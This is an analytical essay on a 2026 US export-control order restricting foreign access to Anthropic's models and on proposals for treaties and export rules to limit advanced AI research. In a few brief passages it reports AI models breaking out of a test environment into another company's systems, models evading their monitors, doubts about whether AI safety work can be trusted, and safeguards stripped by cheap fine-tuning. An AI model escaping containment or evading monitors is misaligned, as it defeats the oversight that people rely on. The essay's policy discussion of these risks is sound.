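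After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the requirements again.

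On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had improved its safeguards in the meantime. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what technical or policy changes had satisfied the department.

### The provisions behind the order

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The same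 act had earlier led Commerce to consider, and then drop, a broad set of controls on AI.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds section 744.22 an odd choice, because it concerns particular countries while the order covered all foreign persons. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks public reports of the models' offensive abilities support a finding of risk, but it knows of no precedent for using that risk to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

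The difficulty of knowing who is behind an online account supports better identity checks more strongly than it supports a rule based on nationality. The government could argue that a rule limited to listed countries might achieve little, because a Russian intelligence officer could sign up as a Canadian. But the officer could also sign up as an American, and the letter did not restrict American users.

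### What Anthropic would have exported

Export law applies only if something is exported, and it isn't obvious what is being exported when a person in Toronto types a question to a model on an American server. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three possibilities.

| Possible export | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
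| Model weights | Foreign staff with access to them, and any foreign person who gets a copy | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users who ask for controlled information | Officials must identify the listed item that the information helps someone develop or use |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

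Weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. But a control on the weights alone would have affected only foreign employees who work with them, not customers in London or Toronto, since the weights stay on the company's servers.

Under the argument about outputs, some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. If a foreign user asks how to build a program that breaks into a computer, the answer might count as technology for developing intrusion software, while an answer about Portuguese grammar would not. Officials could therefore require a licence for only some answers. Anthropic's classifiers already sort requests in a broadly similar way.

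Lutnick's letter instead named the two models and did not identify any outputs or any listed items that they would help someone develop. Mayer Brown adds that the act covers information "necessary" for such items, while the regulations use the narrower term "required".

Access is the broadest theory, and the only one that could justify the order's cutoff of ordinary users. The regulations apply to a foreign person inside the United States only if technology or source code is "released" to that person. *Harvard Law Review* points out that BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access does not reveal the underlying technology. A customer of Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing also weaken the access theory, and Mayer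 Brown notes that they were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

Commerce's best reply would be that access to a model amounts to release, because developers can train a new model on an existing model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories copied its models' abilities this way.

*Harvard Law Review* responds with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though an engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it. The comparison works well for foreign employees and users inside the United States, but less well for users abroad, because sending controlled object code out of the country is still an export. For users abroad, the simpler objection is that Anthropic sent them only the model's answers, not the model itself.

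Distillation also requires asking a model far more questions than most people ask. The risk of distillation could justify limits on unusually heavy use, but it is a weak reason to cut off a Canadian who uses the model to draft contracts.

Anthropic might also have relied on the exemption for published software, since it had offered Fable 5 to the general public. But that argument would have been hard to reconcile with its other main defence, that customers never receive the model.

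Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo that the letter "is so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". He may be right, but a company that faced criminal penalties and had less than 90 minutes was unlikely to act on that reading.

Other laws offered no easy substitute. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Commerce could have added the models to its control list instead. The only entry for model weights was 4E091, which the government had stopped enforcing a year earlier. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category called 0Y521 to publish technical criteria for models that concern it. Other developers could then check whether their models met the criteria, which they could not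 do from a private letter to Anthropic.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce clearer authority. The House had passed it in January by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Its supporters were mainly concerned about Chinese companies that rent American chips through the cloud, but the bill's wording covers any item under American export control.

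Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, remote access occurs when a foreign person uses a controlled item through a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location, and the commerce secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The Commerce Department could then require licences for such access and impose penalties, much as it does for exports.

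Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence that Commerce did not yet have this power. A January statement by the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" supports their view (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026). This evidence is limited because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that officials may already have, and one chamber's view in 2026 does not settle the meaning of a 2018 act. The department's own opinions on cloud computing are stronger evidence.

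The bill would end the argument over "release" but would not solve the other problems that the June order exposed. Its definition of remote access does not require the foreign person to be abroad. A French engineer in San Francisco who queries a server in Oregon would apparently be accessing it remotely, so laboratories could still need licences for their own staff.

It also contains no test for which models are dangerous. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including the risk they address and their economic effect, but would not need the committees' approval. Because this duty concerns regulations, it might not apply to a letter to one company.

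The Senate version was still a bill on 25 June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it.

### A lawsuit that ended before a ruling

Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and indicated that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and that the model's answers were informational materials.

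Access returned a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers as saying that companies building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". The courts have therefore never considered whether remote use of a model is an export. Similarly, the government changed its encryption rules before the courts finally decided Bernstein's case.

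The outcome suggests that short orders are hard to challenge. A company can lose two weeks of business before a judge hears its arguments, and by then there may be no order left for the court to stop. Commerce can still issue another letter on the same legal theory.

### Foreign researchers inside the laboratory

The order affected research through the deemed-export rule. Suppose two Indian engineers at Anthropic were testing Fable 5's safeguards, one a permanent resident of the United States and the other on a temporary work visa. After the letter arrived, the permanent resident could keep running the model, but the company needed a licence before the engineer on the visa could run it.

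Rozenshtein saw at once that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the fault. A safeguard is difficult to repair without running the model, because engineers have to see which requests get through and check that a fix doesn't block too many harmless ones. Anthropic trained and tested its new classifier while the controls were in force. It has not published how many of its staff lost access or whether this delayed the work.

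The number of staff who needed a licence may have been large, though nobody has published a figure. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that people born abroad make up as much as 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories. The share who needed a licence must have been smaller, because many people born abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents. The order also applied only to Anthropic, so the paper overstates its effect in concluding that it excluded most of these laboratories' engineers from their own best models.

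The second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. From 26 to 30 June, they could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the company still formally needed a licence to let them use Fable 5, the version whose safeguards had caused the alarm.

Researchers outside the company faced the same obstacle. Anthropic says the British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. The institute's staff counted as foreign persons under the June letter, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let them check the repair. The Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation could test it freely, and Anthropic says the center's researchers judged both the old and new safeguards very strong. The order therefore reduced independent scrutiny of a safety fault when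 it was most useful.

The exemption for fundamental research offered no help, since Anthropic does not intend to publish its leading models.

Commerce has reason to be concerned about foreign employees, since someone with access to the weights could steal them or take unpublished methods to another country. But an American could also steal the weights, and most staff who test safeguards can work through the same interface as customers, which gives them no way to copy the weights. A narrower order could have restricted access to the weights and left that interface open.

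American officials had drawn such distinctions before. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy at the State Department and the White House, recalled in an interview that the Biden administration generally left deemed exports out of its controls on emerging technology because it worried about the effect on business in the United States (Schneider 2026, *Emergency Pod*). An exemption for employees is also easy to write, since Lutnick needed only part of a sentence for it in the second letter.

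A future order could be easier to carry out. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it can collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the company can identify foreign users, it need not withdraw a model from Americans. A second order would then face less political opposition in the United States, but foreign researchers would be no better off.

### Criteria, consultation and Congress

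On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether open-weight models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access and by what criteria.

The last question was hard to answer from public statements because officials had given different reasons for the order. The letter cited military intelligence. Sacks described a fault that Anthropic should repair. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an administration official said the models should stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could repair its safeguards, but it had little control over how quickly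 federal agencies secured their networks.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department had based its decision on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from another company. He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval.

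Kessler's general account of is-informed letters explains the procedure for the letter, but the four members had pointed out that the act's provision on emerging technologies has its own requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. They asked whether Commerce had met these requirements or had some basis for bypassing them. If the letter depended on that provision, Kessler's account does not answer their question.

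At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Anthropic objected to the order because the government issued it without published evidence or standards. The company did not dispute that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with outside testing and protection against political favouritism.

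Anthropic then began to draft a way of scoring weaknesses in safeguards with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score would depend on how much a weakness adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it and how easily someone could discover it. The comparison with existing tools resembles an old test in export control, which is whether a foreign buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. Officials could cite the scores when they act, but companies would be judging their own products unless a government laboratory or another independent body did the scoring. The proposal also covers only faults in safeguards, not whether a company should release the model at all.

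### The case for the order

The export lawyer Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. Dual-use rules exist to govern technology such as a leading AI model with both civilian and offensive uses. On this view, officials who believed that foreign users could unlock dangerous capabilities had good reason to act before they had a perfect rule.

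Schneider adds that a government knows a fighter aircraft's speed, range and weapons years before it decides who may buy one, but within days of an AI model's release, millions of users may find abilities that even a thousand testers missed. Officials cannot set a threshold in advance for an ability that nobody has discovered, so they need a way to respond quickly after a release.

The is-informed letter met that need. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical goods pass through a chokepoint, and that a cloud service has no warehouse to inspect or serial numbers to trace. Yet both models were offline within hours, so the company's servers were an effective chokepoint. But the government and the company had no way to sort the models' users.

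The letter was also easy to reverse. Commerce lifted these controls in 18 days, whereas the Wassenaar members needed four years to correct the intrusion-software entry of 2013. That speed is an advantage, although the department could have avoided some of the harm by exempting laboratory staff and allied testers at the start.

The facts needed to judge whether the danger justified an immediate worldwide order are still in dispute. The government has not published the evaluation that Kessler mentioned, and Anthropic relies on its own tests and its own account of the federal center's view. Officials can reasonably impose an emergency restriction before they are certain, but the case for keeping it weakens each day they do not explain what the developer must change.

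### Allies without an exemption

The order applied the same rules to a British bank as to a Russian intelligence service. According to Gizmodo, President Trump refused British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption. French president Emmanuel Macron met Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during the G7 summit to discuss European access to their companies' best models.

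The partial lifting on 26 June also favoured American institutions. It exempted them and their foreign employees, so a French engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American company but not at a French one. Semafor reported that the US government had been concerned about a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

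The United States had recently sought cooperation on quantum computers and chip-making equipment by offering exemptions to allies that adopt matching controls. With the June letter, by contrast, allied governments had nothing to match and could not have qualified for an exemption in advance, because neither the control nor its criteria existed until the letter arrived.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that allies must now assume Washington can withdraw access to American models within days, regardless of alliances or any remedy in customers' contracts. They say the danger will grow. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings, and an organisation that lost Mythos 5 for two weeks could still address those by installing updates and changing weak passwords. The loss would matter more if attackers had an equally capable model and defenders did not.

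Graylin and Rosenwasser think the order encouraged other countries to adopt Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off remotely. They cite the Chinese company Z.ai, which released its GLM-5.2 model the next day, and Rio de Janeiro's city government, which published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The timing is poor evidence for their claim, because the developers must have trained these models before the order. At most, the order changed how the developers presented the models. A Japanese laboratory advertised its new model as free of export-control risk, which is clearer evidence that competitors saw a commercial opening.

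Chinese open-weight models had also become popular well before June. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, the Chinese models' share of traffic rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to more than half in 2026. Price and performance could explain much of that growth. The order gave foreign users another reason to switch, but no study has measured how many switched because of it.

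### What followed by December 2026

President Trump had established the government's main framework for reviewing new models in an executive order signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter. The order invites developers to give officials access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials focus on cyber capabilities and other security risks, and can work with the developer to choose trusted partners for early access. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence or permit.

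The June letter made that invitation harder to decline. On the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked what would compel the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". McGuire concluded that the review was mandatory in practice.

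The government could thus use export law to support a domestic review that no statute requires. The threat of export restrictions works because a company that sells worldwide loses most of its market if it cannot serve foreigners, and may have to withdraw from its home market too. The threat would be less effective against a company that built a model only for its own use.

The executive order also set an August deadline for standard tests of new models' security risks. In late June, HSF Kramer found that the government had not published the framework's procedures, standards or definitions, and McGuire understood that some of the evaluation standards were classified. Secret tests may keep attackers from learning what officials fear most, but they also prevent smaller developers and foreign governments from judging whether officials treat two models alike.

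Kessler expected more rules on the release of leading models, but by early December the United States had no general export rule for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule was aimed at remote access to chips and servers. In Congress, a wider AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for committee work in August. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee session in September and new language on containing AI models. He was responding to a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into another company's systems.

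No publicly known arrangement guarantees allies access to American models or a say in restrictions on them. If the Commerce Department sent a similar letter now, an allied government would again have to ask for an exemption after its users had lost access.

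## Proposals for joining export standards with limits on AI research

Researchers were discussing whether states could jointly control AGI research long before the June 2026 letter. In 2001 the sociologist James Hughes argued that governments should regulate AGI as they had regulated earlier technologies, with a responsible agency in each country and international cooperation. In 2009 Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, treated the control of AGI as an arms control problem. He thought AGI might be so destabilising that leaders would cooperate more than usual. He also suggested that AI could help enforce a treaty, since a machine inspector could search a rival's laboratories and report violations without revealing the rival's other secrets.

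In 2010, by contrast, the law professor John McGinnis argued that governments should leave AGI development unregulated and fund research on making it safe. He expected AGI to be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons, which need large facilities, and thought a limit on research in one country might encourage others to hurry. Other sceptics pointed out that nobody could clearly separate AGI from ordinary AI. The lawyer Grant Wilson proposed leaving that judgment to experts. Under his proposed treaty, states would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit a line of research once an expert body found reasonable cause for concern.

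Secrecy has become a weaker objection since then, because developers now train the leading models on thousands of specialised chips in buildings whose size and power use are hard to hide. Every proposal still faces the problem that no clear line separates AGI from ordinary AI.

### Chips as a reward for joining

Recent designs begin with advanced AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agreement would apply a similar rule to the most advanced AI chips, and a new International AI Agency would set and check the safeguards. A state could import these chips in large quantities only while the agency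 found that the state properly regulated its largest training runs.

American chip rules depend mostly on where a buyer is located or headquartered. Belfield's proposed agreement would instead depend on how the importing state regulates AI, so a government that was refused chips would know what to change. This would apply even to China, although he expects the agency to start with American allies and without China.

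Only a few states would have to agree at first. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and only one to three companies carry out many of the production steps. By comparison, each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the regime for nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Most of the chip trade would continue as before, because only about one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to matter.

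Belfield proposes building the system in stages. Companies would first report the identity and owner of each advanced chip to a registry, which could begin with reports from six firms. Auditors would then make random checks, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing chip. Manufacturers would later add security features, including a way to verify a chip's location. In the last stage, exporters would withhold chips from states outside the agency.

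The location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a coded challenge that only one chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem more distant, but can't make it seem closer without extracting its secret key.

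Belfield accepts that the agreement would reward smuggling, and that importers such as Saudi Arabia might resent a division between states that are allowed the chips and those that are not. In 2024 he judged that smuggling was relatively small, but later evidence makes that doubtful. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American prosecution of a single network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months, enough for roughly 5,000 H100s. A registry would help investigators trace such chips, but states would first need to find the ones already missing.

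Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a system that could stop any training run above an agreed number of operations. They name the Wassenaar Arrangement as one of their models, along with the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes. They would supplement export controls on chips and chip-making tools with production quotas, identity checks on buyers and chips that enforce a limit on operations.

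Wassenaar is a poor model by the proposal's own standard. The proposal argues that enforcement without verification "invites covert circumvention", yet nobody inspects how Wassenaar members enforce their lists. It also needs quick decisions, which Wassenaar's consensus rule makes difficult. A panel of experts would regularly revise the training threshold to account for new models that match older ones' test results with less computing. The proposal cites the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update such thresholds without full parliamentary approval.

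### A draft treaty that restricts research itself

Chip agreements limit what researchers can use, but leave them free to find better methods. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A later draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, also restricts research directly. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council on which each would have a veto.

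The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations as the limit allows. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

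Export controls would support these limits. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another with 14 days' notice, but sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial, as exports of large drones do under the Missile Technology Control Regime. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval, because a state could import a production line, leave the treaty and keep making chips for years.

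Scher and colleagues restrict research because better methods would otherwise defeat the limits on training. They use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability have fallen by a factor of three each year:

operations needed after t years = operations needed today ÷ 3ᵗ

At that rate, a threefold reduction each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years (ln(100) ÷ ln(3)). Developers could then reach the capability the ban was meant to prevent without asking for approval. Sixteen H100s would need about two years for the larger run and about a week for the smaller one. A single discovery can also shorten the 4.2 years considerably. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

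The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers methods for training across scattered sites and improvements in AI chips. An international office would classify each restricted activity as controlled, which means open to monitoring, or prohibited. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. Medical AI, climate models and robotics for specific tasks would remain unrestricted.

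Inspectors can count chips, but to check limits on research they would have to monitor people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Member countries would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. According to the draft, these measures work better for monitoring large companies than small groups with an unusual idea. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, many times the number of technical staff at the leading companies.

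A more basic weakness of the inspection clause is that the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. A member would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request, up to 20 times a year, but the council makes that request by consensus and initially has only these two members. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to make up for this.

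Scher and colleagues suggest existing export law as one way to carry out the research limits at home. They cite the American deemed-export rule and the old controls on encryption. The deemed-export rule applies only to foreign persons, so it would let an all-American team continue. The encryption controls did not stop the spread of strong cryptography and led to years of litigation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a closer fit, because it makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. Whether the US Constitution permits this is still unresolved. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the question was settled.

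The paper calls research bans "controversial and normally a bad idea" and accepts that governments could abuse the monitoring. It argues that an unrestricted race would be worse, because superintelligence might end up controlled by a handful of people or by nobody. That argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is. The paper maintains that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or that a halt would fail, could reasonably oppose one.

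They also accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose to build it in stages. A companion research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), separates the ability to halt AI development, which it calls an "off switch", from the decision to do so. States that disagree about a halt might still build parts of the off switch. A chip registry, for example, would help enforce today's export controls even if nobody ordered a halt.

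### Why drone limits do not transfer to research

An engineer can calculate a drone's range before it is sold, and a range of 300 km will be the same next year, but research results have no comparable measure. If a team finds a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, the method could help a hospital with few scans of a rare disease, an army with few photographs of a new tank, and a company trying to build AGI. Nobody can say at the time of the discovery which use will matter most.

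Many proposals use a count of training operations because it gives officials a specific number, but the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. A rule based on the effect of research, such as whether it would "significantly increase" a model's abilities, avoids that problem but requires officials to predict results that the researchers don't have yet.

Existing export law generally restricts knowledge only when it relates to a listed product, which leaves most general methods unrestricted. AGI controls target those methods, so a joint system that kept the product requirement would do little about AGI. Without that requirement, the system would restrict medical research in hospitals as well as military research.

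The MIRI draft would restrict AI research far more severely than any export regime, yet most of the software in an autonomous weapon could escape it. A drone's tank-recognition model would be too small to reach the draft's thresholds, as it would be under the AI Diffusion Rule, and its developer might describe it as robotics for a specific task. The draft even lets officials exempt self-driving vehicles from the training limits if they consider the vehicles safe.

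The proposed AI treaty would affect drones mainly through their processors. Members would need authorisation to sell any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process to a non-member, even if the chip was not designed for AI. Many drones carry such chips. Negotiators would have to decide whether the rule covers a chip inside a finished drone. If it does, much of the drone trade with non-members would fall under the treaty.

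### Five possible links, from weakest to strongest

States could still partly connect the two sets of rules. The table lists possible links, starting with the loosest. Published proposals support the first and last. The end-use trigger extends a suggestion by SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann, while the licence exception and the joint review are illustrations based on existing rules.

| Link | Who must agree | What officials check | Easiest evasion |
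|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Any group of willing states | Whether a system fits the common description | Selling its parts separately |
| One end-use trigger | Each state that issues licences | What the buyer plans to do | Ordering through a civilian company |
| Licence exception for safety research | One government at a time | The recipient, the purpose and the material | Presenting work on capability as safety research |
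| Joint review of licences | Agencies willing to share files | All of a buyer's orders together | Front companies and outside suppliers |
| Treaty with inspection | The United States and China, then nearly everyone else | Chips, training runs and researchers | Hidden chips, or small teams with better methods |

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues aim to establish a common vocabulary for military AI. Their definition covers systems that depend on modern AI methods with specific risks, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings, and whose AI contributes to decisions about lethal force, with or without human oversight. A program that recommends targets to an officer would meet this definition but not the United Nations experts' definition of September 2026, because the officer would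 still decide whether to attack.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a voluntary consortium to set and update testing standards. The tests would measure performance in new environments, because a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Each government would test its own weapons and could keep sensitive details secret. An export authority could also ask for results from terrain like the buyer's. That would give the definition some practical effect, though a government that wants the sale would be judging its own product.

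Some proponents of export standards for autonomous systems want them partly to protect research. They fear that governments will restrict publications, travel and software as civilian AI becomes more useful to armies. They therefore ask universities and companies to disclose military funding and to keep military staff, models and infrastructure separate from civilian ones. This separation would also give licensing officers better evidence of a project's purpose, though it would not stop an army from downloading the civilian work.

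States could write Brockmann's end-use trigger, integration into fully autonomous weapons, into the rules for drones, chips, rented computing and technical assistance alike. Suppose a foreign company asks a professor in Toronto to help adapt a planning model. She would need a licence if she knew the company would install the model in an autonomous weapon, even though anyone can download it. She would not need one to help with a crop survey.

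This approach doesn't restrict the content of research. Papers would have to stay exempt, since an author can't know what every reader intends. But whether the controls apply depends on what the exporter knows, and a buyer can lie. They also wouldn't cover a company that loses control of a general model, because that company never planned to build a weapon.

**Licence exception for safety research.** This exception is meant to allow exchanges that other controls would block. It could build on the 2017 exemptions for security researchers, which depend on the purpose of an exchange and on who receives the information. A government could combine these exemptions with a list of approved recipients. The United States has had such a list for other goods since 2007. Under its Validated End User programme, which Gomes discusses, approved foreign organisations can receive certain items without a separate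 licence for each shipment.

An approved laboratory could then send a government safety institute abroad an unpublished account of how a model evades its monitors. The exception could also cover foreign employees, whom the June 2026 letter barred from their own company's models. Both sides would keep records of what they sent and why. Officials would still have to decide whether the work was really about safety, and small universities might wait a long time for approval.

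**Joint review of licences.** Different offices often see only part of what a buyer is doing. A company might order long-endurance drones from one country, rent several hundred AI chips in another and hire engineers from a third to teach it image recognition. Each request could look civilian, even though together they might point to a programme for autonomous weapons. If the three governments compared applications before deciding, they could ask better questions and avoid undercutting one another.

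Such a review would not need a common list, and two or three governments could start it. Wassenaar members already notify one another when they refuse a licence, but usually too late to affect the next sale. The obstacle is trust, because applications contain trade secrets that a partner government might pass to its own companies. A joint review would also miss anything that does not need a licence, including public models and domestic research.

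**Treaty with inspection.** Of the five proposals, only a treaty modeled on MIRI's would limit what a company may do with its own staff in its own country. This makes it the only one that directly addresses loss of control over AGI. It is also the hardest to agree on, and states would have to add separate rules on weapons to cover small autonomous systems.

### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

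The argument for sharing safety research with a rival is that if a badly controlled AGI could harm everyone, each country benefits when the others know how to control theirs. But much of this research also makes AI more useful. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer in a hospital and also more valuable to an army. A tool that explains a model's internal workings might help its developers find a dangerous goal or train a stronger model.

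Early writers on AGI hoped that governments could speed up safety research and slow down capability research, but they soon found the two hard to tell apart. Scher and colleagues judge research by its effect, whatever it is called. Their draft treaty would restrict a safety technique that also made training much cheaper. The head of the treaty's technical body could allow safety evaluations that exceed the training limits, but the United States or China could veto the decision.

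The draft also provides for accidental discoveries. Each country would have a secure channel for reporting them to the international office for research controls, which would help a laboratory that finds something too dangerous to publish. But the office would need strict rules on access. Every member state would have a representative there, so a method for building superintelligence cheaply could otherwise reach the governments that the treaty is meant to keep from using it.

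Methods for verifying what chips are doing are among the easier topics for rivals to share, and the draft calls on its members to develop them together. Both sides need to trust the same meter or seal, and knowing how it works is little help in training a model, though knowing its flaws would help someone cheat. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share because the questions might describe steps towards a weapon, but rivals could agree on how to run and report a test without exchanging the questions. New training methods are the hardest to share because the recipient gains capability as well as safety.

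Researchers also disagree about whether to rely on AI to do safety research. OpenAI once had a team with that goal, and Anthropic has made it a focus of its work. If this approach can succeed, a long halt on AI development could delay the tools that would make AI safe. Scher and colleagues call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early AGIs may be unable to solve the problem quickly, that stronger ones would be more dangerous to rely on, and that nobody may be able to tell whether an AGI's work is honest.

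The disagreement is over whether AI will become a useful safety researcher before it becomes too dangerous to control. Progress since the draft appeared has made both possibilities more pressing. The August 2025 draft said that existing models could not obviously do much to advance the creation of superintelligence, so it concentrated on stopping new training. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. By the draft's reasoning, governments would therefore also have to monitor how people use existing models, which is harder and more intrusive.

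### Open weights and the case against restricting them

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models can make AI less safe. Most countries can't train a leading model. He cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips AI needs. Open weights let governments and companies elsewhere run and adapt AI on their own machines. If they lose that option, he expects them to depend more on foreign clouds, use unapproved tools in secret or turn to suppliers with less oversight.

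He also argues that such restrictions miss the main weakness. Researchers removed a model's safeguards by training it further on as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. This worked on both an open model and a closed one that customers could adapt online, so secrecy alone doesn't protect a model. Open models are still harder to control, because a company can monitor or withdraw an online service but nobody can recall a file from everyone who has downloaded it.

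Barnett and Scher reply that the open release of highly capable models would drastically increase the danger from malicious users, for example by helping them make biological weapons. They doubt that better defences could keep up, because some weapons are much easier to build than to defend against. Gomes, however, is mainly concerned with access to models that ordinary servers can run, while Barnett and Scher are mainly concerned with the most powerful models. A government could restrict only the most powerful ones, but as methods improve, ordinary servers will be able to run models that would once have counted as dangerous.

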